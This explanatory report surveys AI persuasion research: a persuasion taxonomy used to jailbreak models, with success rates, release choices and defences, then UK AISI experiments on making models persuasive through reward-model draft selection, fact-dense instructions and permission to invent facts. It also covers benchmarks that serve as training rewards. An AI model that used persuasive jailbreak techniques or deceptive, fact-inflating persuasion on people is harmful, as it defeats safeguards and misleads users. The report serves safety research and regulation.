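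The 92% figure is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt worked, not the share of persuasive messages that worked. Each request could be tried with all 40 techniques in each of ten trials, for up to 400 attempts. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only those with the highest harm score counted as successes. That is a fairly strict standard, but *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the scoring methods then in use significantly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgements. Zeng and colleagues also left open whether the replies would cause real-world harm, since people can find some of the same information online.

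Two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude 1 and Claude 2, resisted every persuasive request in a test with three trials. Zeng and colleagues speculated that they may have done so because Anthropic used feedback from another AI in training.

### The release decision

Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their results before they published the paper in January 2024. They made the taxonomy public but withheld the model they had trained to reword requests persuasively. They offered the jailbreak data only to researchers whose applications they had reviewed. The paper included several examples of successful jailbreaks, with sensitive details removed from the models' replies.

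The researchers gave two main reasons for publishing. A Reddit user had already used an emotional appeal to get past a chatbot's refusal, so the weakness was known and needed systematic study. They also thought a widespread attack by ordinary users was unlikely, because most people would find it hard to turn harmful requests into persuasive ones at scale, even with the taxonomy.

Zeng and colleagues loosened the restrictions over the following months. The project's public repository contained the taxonomy and code for applying its techniques. In April 2024, they added another way to generate persuasive prompts without the harmful examples they had withheld. In October they moved the data to the Hugging Face website in what they called "a more open format", explaining that the attack was "less effective now". Their announcement included no figures for the decline.

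On the dataset's page, *Persuasive-Jailbreaker-Data*, the researchers ask visitors to share their contact details and accept a licence. The licence allows both research and commercial use, but it forbids users to pass the data on and lets the researchers demand its deletion at any time. The researchers would struggle to enforce these terms against someone who gave a false name. Demand seems small, as the page has shown 19 downloads in a month.

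OpenAI responded to the disclosure by giving the team free credits to use its models for further research. According to Hirsch, the paper won the Best Social Impact Paper award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences in the field.

### Defences and safety tests

The paper included countermeasures, which many papers on AI attacks lack. In the most effective one, a second model reduced each message to its core request, so the target model saw the request without the persuasion. Zeng and colleagues found that this cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 2%, but it also lowered the model's score on a ten-point test of general helpfulness from 8.97 to 6.65. Instructing GPT-4 to resist persuasion reduced the success rate to 38% and barely affected its helpfulness (8.85). Both defences also worked against some other kinds of jailbreak.

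Within weeks of the paper's publication, other researchers included its persuasive prompts in *HarmBench* (2024), a standard framework for measuring how well models refuse harmful requests under attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as closely tied to adversarial training, in which developers use attacks on a model to train it to refuse. Developers could therefore use the persuasion research in safety training, but this isn't evidence that any company has trained a model on these prompts.

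*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is another widely applicable test that includes persuasion. It contains 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics, each reworded in 20 ways, including slang, translation and ciphers. Five of the rewordings use techniques from the taxonomy, which gives 2,200 persuasive versions. The team tested more than 50 models on the benchmark. Zeng and Ruoxi Jia, who had both worked on the taxonomy, were on this team, so some of the defensive reuse came from the original researchers.

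The taxonomy has also helped with detection. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) condensed it into six categories within a broader classification of jailbreaks. They asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack an Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations. Students used persuasion in 250 of these and succeeded in 36 (14.4%), compared with 7 of the 110 conversations with no recognisable technique (6.4%). Many conversations combined several techniques, so the difference can't be attributed to persuasion alone, but the result suggests that people without specialist training can sometimes use persuasion successfully.

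Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether their classification helped GPT-5 recognise jailbreak attempts in 91 conversations where the attack had succeeded. GPT-5 identified 65.9% of them without the classification and 78.0% with it. It gained 13 correct answers and lost 2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test included no harmless conversations, so it couldn't measure whether the classification also increased false alarms. Persuasion was only one of the seven families of attack in the classification, and the researchers did not measure its contribution separately.

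Researchers were still using the persuasive prompts in August 2026. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of how to instil safe behaviour from the start of a model's training, used 50 of them as one of its robustness tests.

### How newer models respond

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a recent model that anyone can download, on the SORRY-Bench requests, excluding 37 that overlapped with the study's own training data. The model complied with 17.1% of the remaining 403 requests when they were worded plainly, and with 31% to 59% when they were phrased persuasively, depending on the technique.

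These percentages aren't comparable with the 92% from 2024, because Barmina and colleagues tried each wording once instead of repeating the attack until it worked. Some of the requests are also fairly mild, since the benchmark covers subjects such as legal advice, which many developers are willing to let their models discuss. But the gap between plain and persuasive wording is still large, so this weakness persisted in at least one capable open model more than two years after Zeng and colleagues described it. The result doesn't show how the leading commercial models would respond.

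Barmina and colleagues closed the gap on this test with a small amount of further training. They trained the model on about 7,000 examples that paired a harmful request with a supportive refusal, such as directing a suicidal person to a crisis line. The training used a single high-end graphics processor. Afterwards, the model complied with almost none of the SORRY-Bench requests, whether plain or persuasive.

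The improvement didn't carry over to a different test. On 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, which checks whether models can distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones that look similar, the retrained model refused only 17.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original. Barmina and colleagues concluded that the protection generalised poorly beyond the five areas covered by the training examples, which included self-harm and weapons.

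### What publication added

Publishing the taxonomy probably did little to help people persuade others. Most of the techniques appear in general works on persuasion, and salespeople and con artists will know many of them from experience. The project's repository presented the taxonomy as a way "to help you be more persuasive", but Zeng and colleagues tested it only on models, leaving later researchers to find out whether people would respond to the same messages.

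Only the link to models was new, and even that had a precedent in the Reddit user's emotional appeal. A skilled attacker could have gone from that example to a systematic search through a persuasion textbook. A list of definitions with code to apply them helped casual users more, because they no longer had to work out which appeals to try.

Models are easier to protect from these techniques than people are. Private disclosure was worthwhile because Meta and OpenAI could fix their own services centrally before the public knew, although Meta could not update the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. Companies can't retrain a person as they can a model, and a filter that strips persuasion from prompts doesn't help someone when a chatbot uses the same techniques on her. In her talk *Persuade AIs*, Shi said that her laboratory had since begun studying how to reduce the harm from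 AI that persuades people, but she did not describe a working defence.

### Whether withholding the data mattered

Later attack and safety researchers did not need the restricted data. In *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025) generated their own data from the published work. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which describes a way to keep safety tests up to date, used the released code to produce 1,000 new persuasive prompts. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) drew on established persuasion principles and made its code and data public.

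The restriction may have mattered more for people who would have copied a ready-made prompt but not run code to create one. For about nine months they had to apply for access to the collection, while the companies had time to respond. It is impossible to say how many people the restriction deterred.

The restrictions did little to hinder defenders, because researchers could apply for access or write their own prompts. Withholding the trained model was probably more useful than restricting the data, because the model could have reworded any new request, whereas the dataset covered a fixed set of requests that companies could learn to block. But neither restriction could do much to slow attackers who were able to use the public code. To delay them, Zeng and colleagues would have had to withhold the code as well.

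## The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on what makes AI persuasive

The forty techniques in the taxonomy were tested only on language models. Finding out which approaches work on people takes thousands of volunteers. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities published the largest such test up to then. For a second project in 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers gave newer models the first project's most successful strategy, then compared those models with champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

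### How the 2025 experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments that used 19 models to try to persuade British adults of one of 707 political positions. Ten positions came from YouGov opinion polls. The researchers assembled the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from statements that GPT-4o drafted, half left-leaning and half right-leaning.

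The published sample size, 76,977, is the sum of the three experiments' totals, so it counts anyone who took part in all three as three participants. Based on account numbers on Prolific, the recruitment website, 42,357 different people took part. The institute's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, gives "over 76,000 participants", which most readers will have taken to mean that many different people. The estimates are still sound because the researchers randomly assigned people again in each experiment.

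The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies and told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade the user. Participants learned this only afterwards, when the researchers explained the study's purpose and encouraged them to think about why their views had changed. Arguing from evidence counts as persuasion rather than manipulation under the usual definition, but hiding the aim is mildly deceptive, so these conversations arguably involved some manipulation.

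The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People in the control group mostly chatted with a model about a subject such as cats, dogs or working from home.

### Larger models and newer versions

Many people fear that models will become steadily more persuasive as companies build bigger ones. To test this, the researchers gave ten freely available models from the Qwen and Llama families the same extra training in ordinary conversation, so that the models would differ mainly in size. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (its trained weights), moved opinions by 1.2 points, while the largest, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7.

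Hackenburg and colleagues then fitted a line through the results for all the models, including commercial ones, using the amount of computation that went into training each model as the measure of its size:

persuasive effect = *a* + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation),

where *a* is a constant. Ten times the computation therefore adds 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), and a hundred times adds about 3.2. That is a real gain, but an expensive one.

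Among the commercial models alone, size did little to predict persuasiveness. Each tenfold increase in size added an estimated 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest both are much larger. Companies use different, undisclosed methods to train their models after the initial stage, and these differences seem to matter more than size.

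The best evidence for this comes from two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably the same size. Across all the conditions of the third experiment, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. An ordinary product update increased persuasiveness by more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. The experiment can't show what OpenAI changed, or whether anyone there knew it would have this effect.

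### Training a model to choose persuasive replies

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive through what they called persuasion post-training. They used two methods on two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it imitates a set of examples. To choose the examples, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the Llama models on 9,270 of them. The training made almost no difference to persuasion (+0.26 points, *p* = 0.23). One possible reason is that a large change in a single person's ratings depends heavily on chance, so many of the selected conversations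 may have been no better written than the rest.

The second method used a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, each with a record of how the participant's opinion had changed.
2. They cut every conversation off after each exchange. A conversation with five exchanges gave them five partial conversations of increasing length.
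3. They used these to train a copy of GPT-4o, through a service that OpenAI sells to its customers, to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. The copy also practised predicting the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it less likely to memorise quirks of the data.
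4. In each new conversation, the persuading model drafted 12 replies to every message from the participant. In the third experiment it drafted 20.
5. The reward model scored the drafts, and the software sent the participant the one with the highest score.

This raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

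Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average from a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. If the drafts' scores follow a bell curve, halving their spread halves the benefit of picking the best one. Increasing the number of drafts from 12 to 20 adds little, since it raises the best score from an average of 1.63 standard deviations above the mean to 1.87.

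In the University of Oxford's press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg said that fine-tuning could make tiny, freely available models as persuasive as the huge commercial ones. However, fine-tuning the study's small 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive conversations did not help. The improvement came from having a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model running on OpenAI's computers, choose among the small model's drafts. Someone could run the small model on a laptop, but not the complete system as the researchers built it. A freely available model might be able to do the scoring instead, though the researchers did not test one.

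The method could probably be improved, because the reward model only compared drafts that followed the same strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues expect it would do better if it could also choose between strategies, for example by switching from statistics to a story when a listener seemed bored.

### Instructions and personal data

Changing the model's instructions was much simpler than using the reward model and worked about as well. The most successful of the eight instructions told the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, concentrate on facts the listener was unlikely to know, cite studies and experts, and avoid emotional appeals. Models given this instruction had an average persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The second-best instruction beat that basic instruction by 1.37 points.

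Some approaches that campaigners regard highly did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which connects a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Human canvassers have changed minds with deep canvassing in field experiments, so the result may be due more to how language models carry out the technique than to the technique itself. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI as less empathetic than a human.

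Using personal information about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried adding it to the model's instructions, including it in the fine-tuning examples and giving it to the reward model. The most detailed version included the participant's age, gender, education, politics, trust in AI and explanation of their starting opinion. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than one point. Unlike the GPT-4 debate trial, these experiments were large enough to measure an effect this small. Telling a model to use facts increased its persuasiveness about five times as much as telling it about the participant.

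### Information density

To find out why some models and instructions persuaded better than others, the researchers focused on information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o identified 466,769 such claims in more than 668,000 messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

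Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded better. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the three experiments, and for 75% among commercial models.

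This is suggestive, but the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that follows the instruction to use facts will also cite more authorities and sound more certain. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but it was imprecise because there were only eight instructions to compare, and the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

The number of claims explains the reward model's success less well. The reward model increased the Llama models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of the 2.32 points the Llama models gained. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps how relevant the claims were to what the participant had just written.

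### The loss of accuracy

A model that persuades people with facts could leave them better informed, provided the facts are true. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score every claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. The professional fact-checkers' scores again agreed well with the model's (0.84).

The share of accurate claims was lower in some of the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The table shows what happened to persuasion and accuracy with four other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

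| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to the Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning the Llama models on successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Moving from the August 2024 to the March 2025 GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to invent facts where useful | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

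The last row compares models allowed to invent facts with models given the ordinary instruction to use facts. Allowing a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that false claims are a by-product of making many claims and not the reason people change their minds. AISI suggests that a model eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material. But the models allowed to invent facts made only slightly more false claims than the others, so the result doesn't show how persuasive a model would be if most of its claims were false.

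Among the Llama and Qwen models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness does not always reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose when people changed a model's instructions or its later training, which are also the changes that require the fewest resources.

To estimate how persuasive an AI model could be with every advantage at once, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effect, based on the AI model, instruction, training and personal data used. The measured effect in these conversations was 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed and 15.9 points overall, compared with an average of 9.4. The AI models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition.

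### AI against expert persuaders

In 2025, the researchers predicted that if persuasion depends on the supply of facts, a machine that can write hundreds of words in a second should beat even a very good human persuader. They tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the AI persuaders. In the three experiments on political opinions, they told every model to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the first project, so the results show what AI can do with the best known strategy rather than how it behaves by default.

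Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of people to compete with the models: random lay people, talented amateurs, debaters and canvassers. To find the amateurs, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All except the lay people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

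| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

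Skill helped, since the debaters moved opinions almost twice as far as the random lay people. But when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments, even the best person's was only 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9. The AI led on all ten issues. Its lead was larger among listeners who were initially less sympathetic to the position, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue.

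Some features of the experiment favoured the AI. Everyone communicated by text, although canvassers normally work face to face and debaters normally speak. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared passages or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to their listeners, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of these experts. The results support the claim that AI is more persuasive than skilled strangers in written conversation, which is narrower than the claim that AI is superhuman at persuasion in general.

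### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, to see whether they could improve by studying the AI that had beaten them, as chess players have. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, and look through their own earlier conversations. They could also see how far each listener's views had shifted and what the AI would have written at any point.

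The debaters applied the lesson about facts, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). In the same experiment, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

Hackenburg and colleagues then handicapped the AI instead. Before coaching, the debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers delayed each of the AI's replies by about a minute and a half and told the models to keep their messages as short as the debaters'.

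Language models are poor at keeping to a word count, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the planned conversations already complete, the next day's target was

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. The formula gives (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words. If the model averages 42 words in the second half, its overall average will be 51.

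With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

This is better evidence for the role of information than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers set the limits themselves. The handicap cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

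The experiment made the AI slower and briefer at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The debaters' 54% increase was a gain of about 1.6 claims, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation after coaching. They tied with an AI that was making 12, so their claims may have been more persuasive on average. The researchers also don't know why making many claims is persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

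### Donations to charity

People can change their answers on a questionnaire without changing what they do. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the models that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that got people to act, and conversations with a lot of information were less effective at prompting political action. For the fourth experiment, the researchers therefore gave listeners a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children.

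The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments. Its new instruction was to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. This shows that AI can influence behaviour as well as stated opinions, at least when people are giving away a small windfall they received a few minutes earlier. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account would be a harder test.

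### How long the effects lasted

In both projects, the researchers later contacted participants again to see how much of the change remained.

| What participants experienced | Effect immediately (points) | Effect later (points) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 | 1 month |
| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1 month |
| Conversation with a 2025–26 model | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months |
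| Conversation with a human persuader | 7.3 | 0.4 (not significant) | 5 to 10 months |

Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message at first, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as a possible transformation of political communication. But the first two rows show that its advantage had shrunk to almost nothing a month later, which isn't apparent from the headline results. The comparison is imprecise because relatively few people had read the message, but the decline was statistically significant (*p* = 0.019). A campaign that needs the effect to last until election day might get nearly as much from a text that takes a minute to read.

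In the longer follow-up, in September 2026, 2,782 people answered the questions again. The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and still 1.5 points larger than that of the human persuaders. Most of the fading seems to happen early. If an effect lost 64% of its strength every month, as GPT-4o's did in the first month, less than 1% would remain after five months. About 14% of the 2026 models' effect remained, although these were different models arguing about partly different issues.

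When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much people donated.

Given these results, a single conversation seems less alarming than it would from the 12.9-point figure alone. The results provide little evidence about people who talk to the same chatbot every day, since repeated conversations might renew the effect or have diminishing returns.

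### What the researchers released

The team put summary data, the analysis code and the full list of political positions from the 2025 experiments in public repositories. The paper's supplement contains the complete wording of all eight strategies, as well as the instruction for the model to present "false, fabricated information clearly and authoritatively" where this might work better than the truth. It also describes how the researchers selected the training data and built the reward model.

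The researchers did not publish the conversations, citing privacy. Their data statement does not list the reward model or the fine-tuned Llama models among the released materials. They probably could not have released the reward model for download anyway, because they trained it through OpenAI's service, which does not give customers the trained parameters.

Hackenburg and colleagues warned in their paper that people with limited computing power could use such techniques to get around the safeguards on commercial models, for example to promote extreme political or religious ideologies. The precautions they reported mainly protected participants: review by ethics boards at Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and by a research board at AISI, informed consent, and the explanation at the end.

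In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues explained that the institute also feared misuse of the transcripts for training, and they cited their own 2025 paper in support. Their experiments with the data had shown that it was dangerous, and the institute's policy now reflected that finding. The public files do include the exact instructions to the models and measurements that the researchers calculated from the transcripts.

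### A method for persuaders and a guide for regulators

The less favourable reading is that a government safety institute funded a persuasion method and then explained how to copy it. AI companies had long used reward models to make chatbots more helpful, so the general technique was not new. But outsiders could not have known beforehand that it works for political persuasion, that choosing among drafts beats imitating successful conversations, or that a dozen drafts are enough.

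Someone who can use a leading commercial model gains little from the reward model, which added only 0.63 points to models of that kind. The method is more useful to a group that has its own engineers and wants to avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The group would still need tens of thousands of conversations in which changes of opinion were measured, which the institute has not released. It could pay people to produce them, but that would take time and a substantial budget.

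Casual users gained a simpler method, a paragraph of plain English instructing the model to use facts. Its advantage over a basic instruction (2.29 points) was almost the same as the reward model's effect on the Llama models. People could have thought of this instruction themselves, but they might equally have chosen storytelling or moral appeals, which many experts recommended. The first project's results showed which to choose, and in the second project, the same instruction helped newer models beat world-champion debaters.

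When the first results appeared in *Science* in December 2025, AISI wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously on a large scale. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public, though nothing in those citations connects the activity to the institute's methods.

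On the more favourable reading, the comparison of two versions of GPT-4o was useful because, without an outside test, the public could not have known that an update had made a popular chatbot considerably more persuasive and less accurate. A law that applied only to models built for persuasion would have missed the change, and so would a rule based on model size. Regulators therefore have a good reason to test every major version of a model, not just new and larger models. The results on personal data are also useful because they suggest that restricting microtargeting would leave most of AI's persuasive power intact.

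The researchers also identified two things that a regulator or company could measure automatically: the number of claims a model makes and the share that are accurate. AISI recommends that developers prioritise accuracy, be open about how they train models and watch for persuasive behaviour in new ones. The institute did not test whether any of these steps offers protection.

The experiments give some idea of how well such measures would work. Requiring accuracy would protect people from false beliefs, but it would probably not make a model much less persuasive, because true claims persuade about as well as false ones. Limiting the length and speed of replies would reduce persuasion, since it cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points, about as much as the gap between the AI and the best human group. But the same limit would make a chatbot worse at explaining a tax form or a medical diagnosis, so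 a company could reasonably apply it only to political conversations. Someone running a downloaded model could also switch the limit off.

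## Persuasion benchmarks and datasets used to train better persuaders

The UK institute's reward model needed more than 56,000 conversations with paid volunteers. To measure persuasion more cheaply, other researchers have built benchmarks, standard tests that a computer can run and score by itself. A safety team could use a benchmark to check a new model in hours, but anyone who has the benchmark can also use it to train a more persuasive model.

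### How a test becomes a training target

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a program scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm works with any numerical score, so any automatic score of persuasiveness can serve as the reward. A developer can also use the score without reinforcement learning, by keeping the best of several drafts or by fine-tuning a model on the highest-scoring examples.

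Experiments with volunteers are much less convenient to train a model against, because each score takes several minutes of someone's time and costs money. Automatic scores avoid that time and expense. Whether a model trained on them persuades people better depends on how closely the scores match people's reactions.

### Learning from likes on Twitter

An early example, *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), came from the software company Adobe. The paper presented a benchmark and a method for training models to do well on it.

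The researchers collected 180 million tweets by companies and found about 1.57 million pairs in which the same account had said much the same thing within 45 days, but one version had received many more likes. Because the company was the same and the message and timing were similar, they attributed the difference in likes mostly to the wording or the picture.

The benchmark asks models to predict which tweet in a pair was more popular, and to rewrite the less popular one. Singh and colleagues trained Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on both tasks. Before training, the model did no better than chance at picking the more popular tweet. Afterwards it was right 81% of the time, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o reached at most 62%.

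The researchers trained another model to judge the rewritten tweets and gave each competitor an Elo rating, the system used in chess. The model trained to persuade scored about 1,300, GPT-4o 1,251 and GPT-4 1,213. These ratings imply that the model trained to persuade would beat GPT-4o about 57% of the time and GPT-4 about 62%.

The judge was trained on the same tweets as the model, including those set aside for the test, so it probably favoured patterns that the model had picked up from them. Likes are also a poor measure of changes of opinion, since someone who likes a coffee chain's photograph may have been a loyal customer for years.

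Singh and colleagues checked their model against opinion data from an experiment that Anthropic had published. They gave models a participant's opening rating of a claim and the argument the participant had read, then asked them to predict the closing rating. The correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.07 for the original Vicuna, 0.47 for the trained version and 0.51 for GPT-4o. The improvement over the original suggests that the model learned something from tweets that also applies to arguments. But people's ratings often change little, so a model might do well by repeating the opening rating, and the comparison didn't include that baseline.

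The European Union's AI Act and a bill then before California's legislature singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them. They argued that such rules would miss a small model with specialised training, and the UK institute's experiments with human participants later supported this point. A propagandist could also learn from the same finding that a small model may be enough.

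### The acceptable use policy

Singh and colleagues argued that measuring persuasive language would raise awareness and help people develop protections, and that these benefits outweighed the risk. To limit misuse of the dataset, they promised an acceptable use policy that would forbid spam, political campaigning, lobbying and passing off AI text as human writing. They said they would monitor and enforce it as best they could.

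Such a policy can restrain a marketing firm with a reputation and a legal department, but it does little to deter an anonymous spammer, the kind of user it is meant to stop. It also covers only the data, so anyone with other records of what people clicked on or liked could follow the published method without agreeing to any terms.

They also planned a staged release, starting with the benchmark and then adding the data in batches of 20%. They would watch how persuasive other people's models became and could change the plan. This is a better safeguard than the policy because it doesn't depend on users being honest. But a single batch would contain more than 300,000 pairs. In their experiments, a model that had seen half of the training data already picked the more popular tweet 73% of the time, or about 65% for unfamiliar companies and later dates.

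The dataset would most help people outside social media companies and large advertisers. Twitter had closed the service that Singh and colleagues used in January 2023, so by 2024 an outsider would have struggled to collect the same tweets. Those companies gained little, since they have their own records of what people respond to.

### Bayesian persuasion

Some researchers have taken a reward from economic theory instead of social media. In the 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked how far a persuader can influence a perfectly rational listener who knows the persuader's motives. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the correct verdict.

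Both initially believe there is a 30% chance of guilt. The judge convicts if the chance is at least 50%, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants.

The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less precise investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

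| | Incriminated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge knows how the investigation works, so when it incriminates someone, she calculates that the chance of guilt is 50% (30 of every 60 such defendants), just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as are guilty, although nobody has lied to her and her reasoning is correct.

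No other investigation would produce more convictions. A rational judge's belief, averaged over all possible results, must equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share *q* of defendants and believes each is at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5 × *q* can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.6.

A chatbot that chooses which true facts to mention has a similar kind of power. But the judge has two protections that someone talking to a chatbot lacks. The prosecutor can't hide an unwelcome result, and the judge knows how the evidence was produced.

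### Training against a simulated listener

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used this theory to build an environment for testing and training persuaders. They took claims from four collections of arguments and debates, including Anthropic's dataset and a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

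The listener in every conversation was another language model, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Cheng and You told it to behave as a rational agent and to rate its support for the claim from 1 to 7. After three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 had raised the listener's rating by an average of 1.27 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62. With only one round, no model raised the rating by more than 0.23 points on average.

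They then trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using about 2,700 examples:

1. The small model received a claim and wrote a message in favour of it.
2. The simulated listener read the message and chose one of the seven ratings.
3. The software calculated the reward, which was higher the more the listener supported the claim.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the small model to make successful messages more likely. The listener stayed the same throughout.

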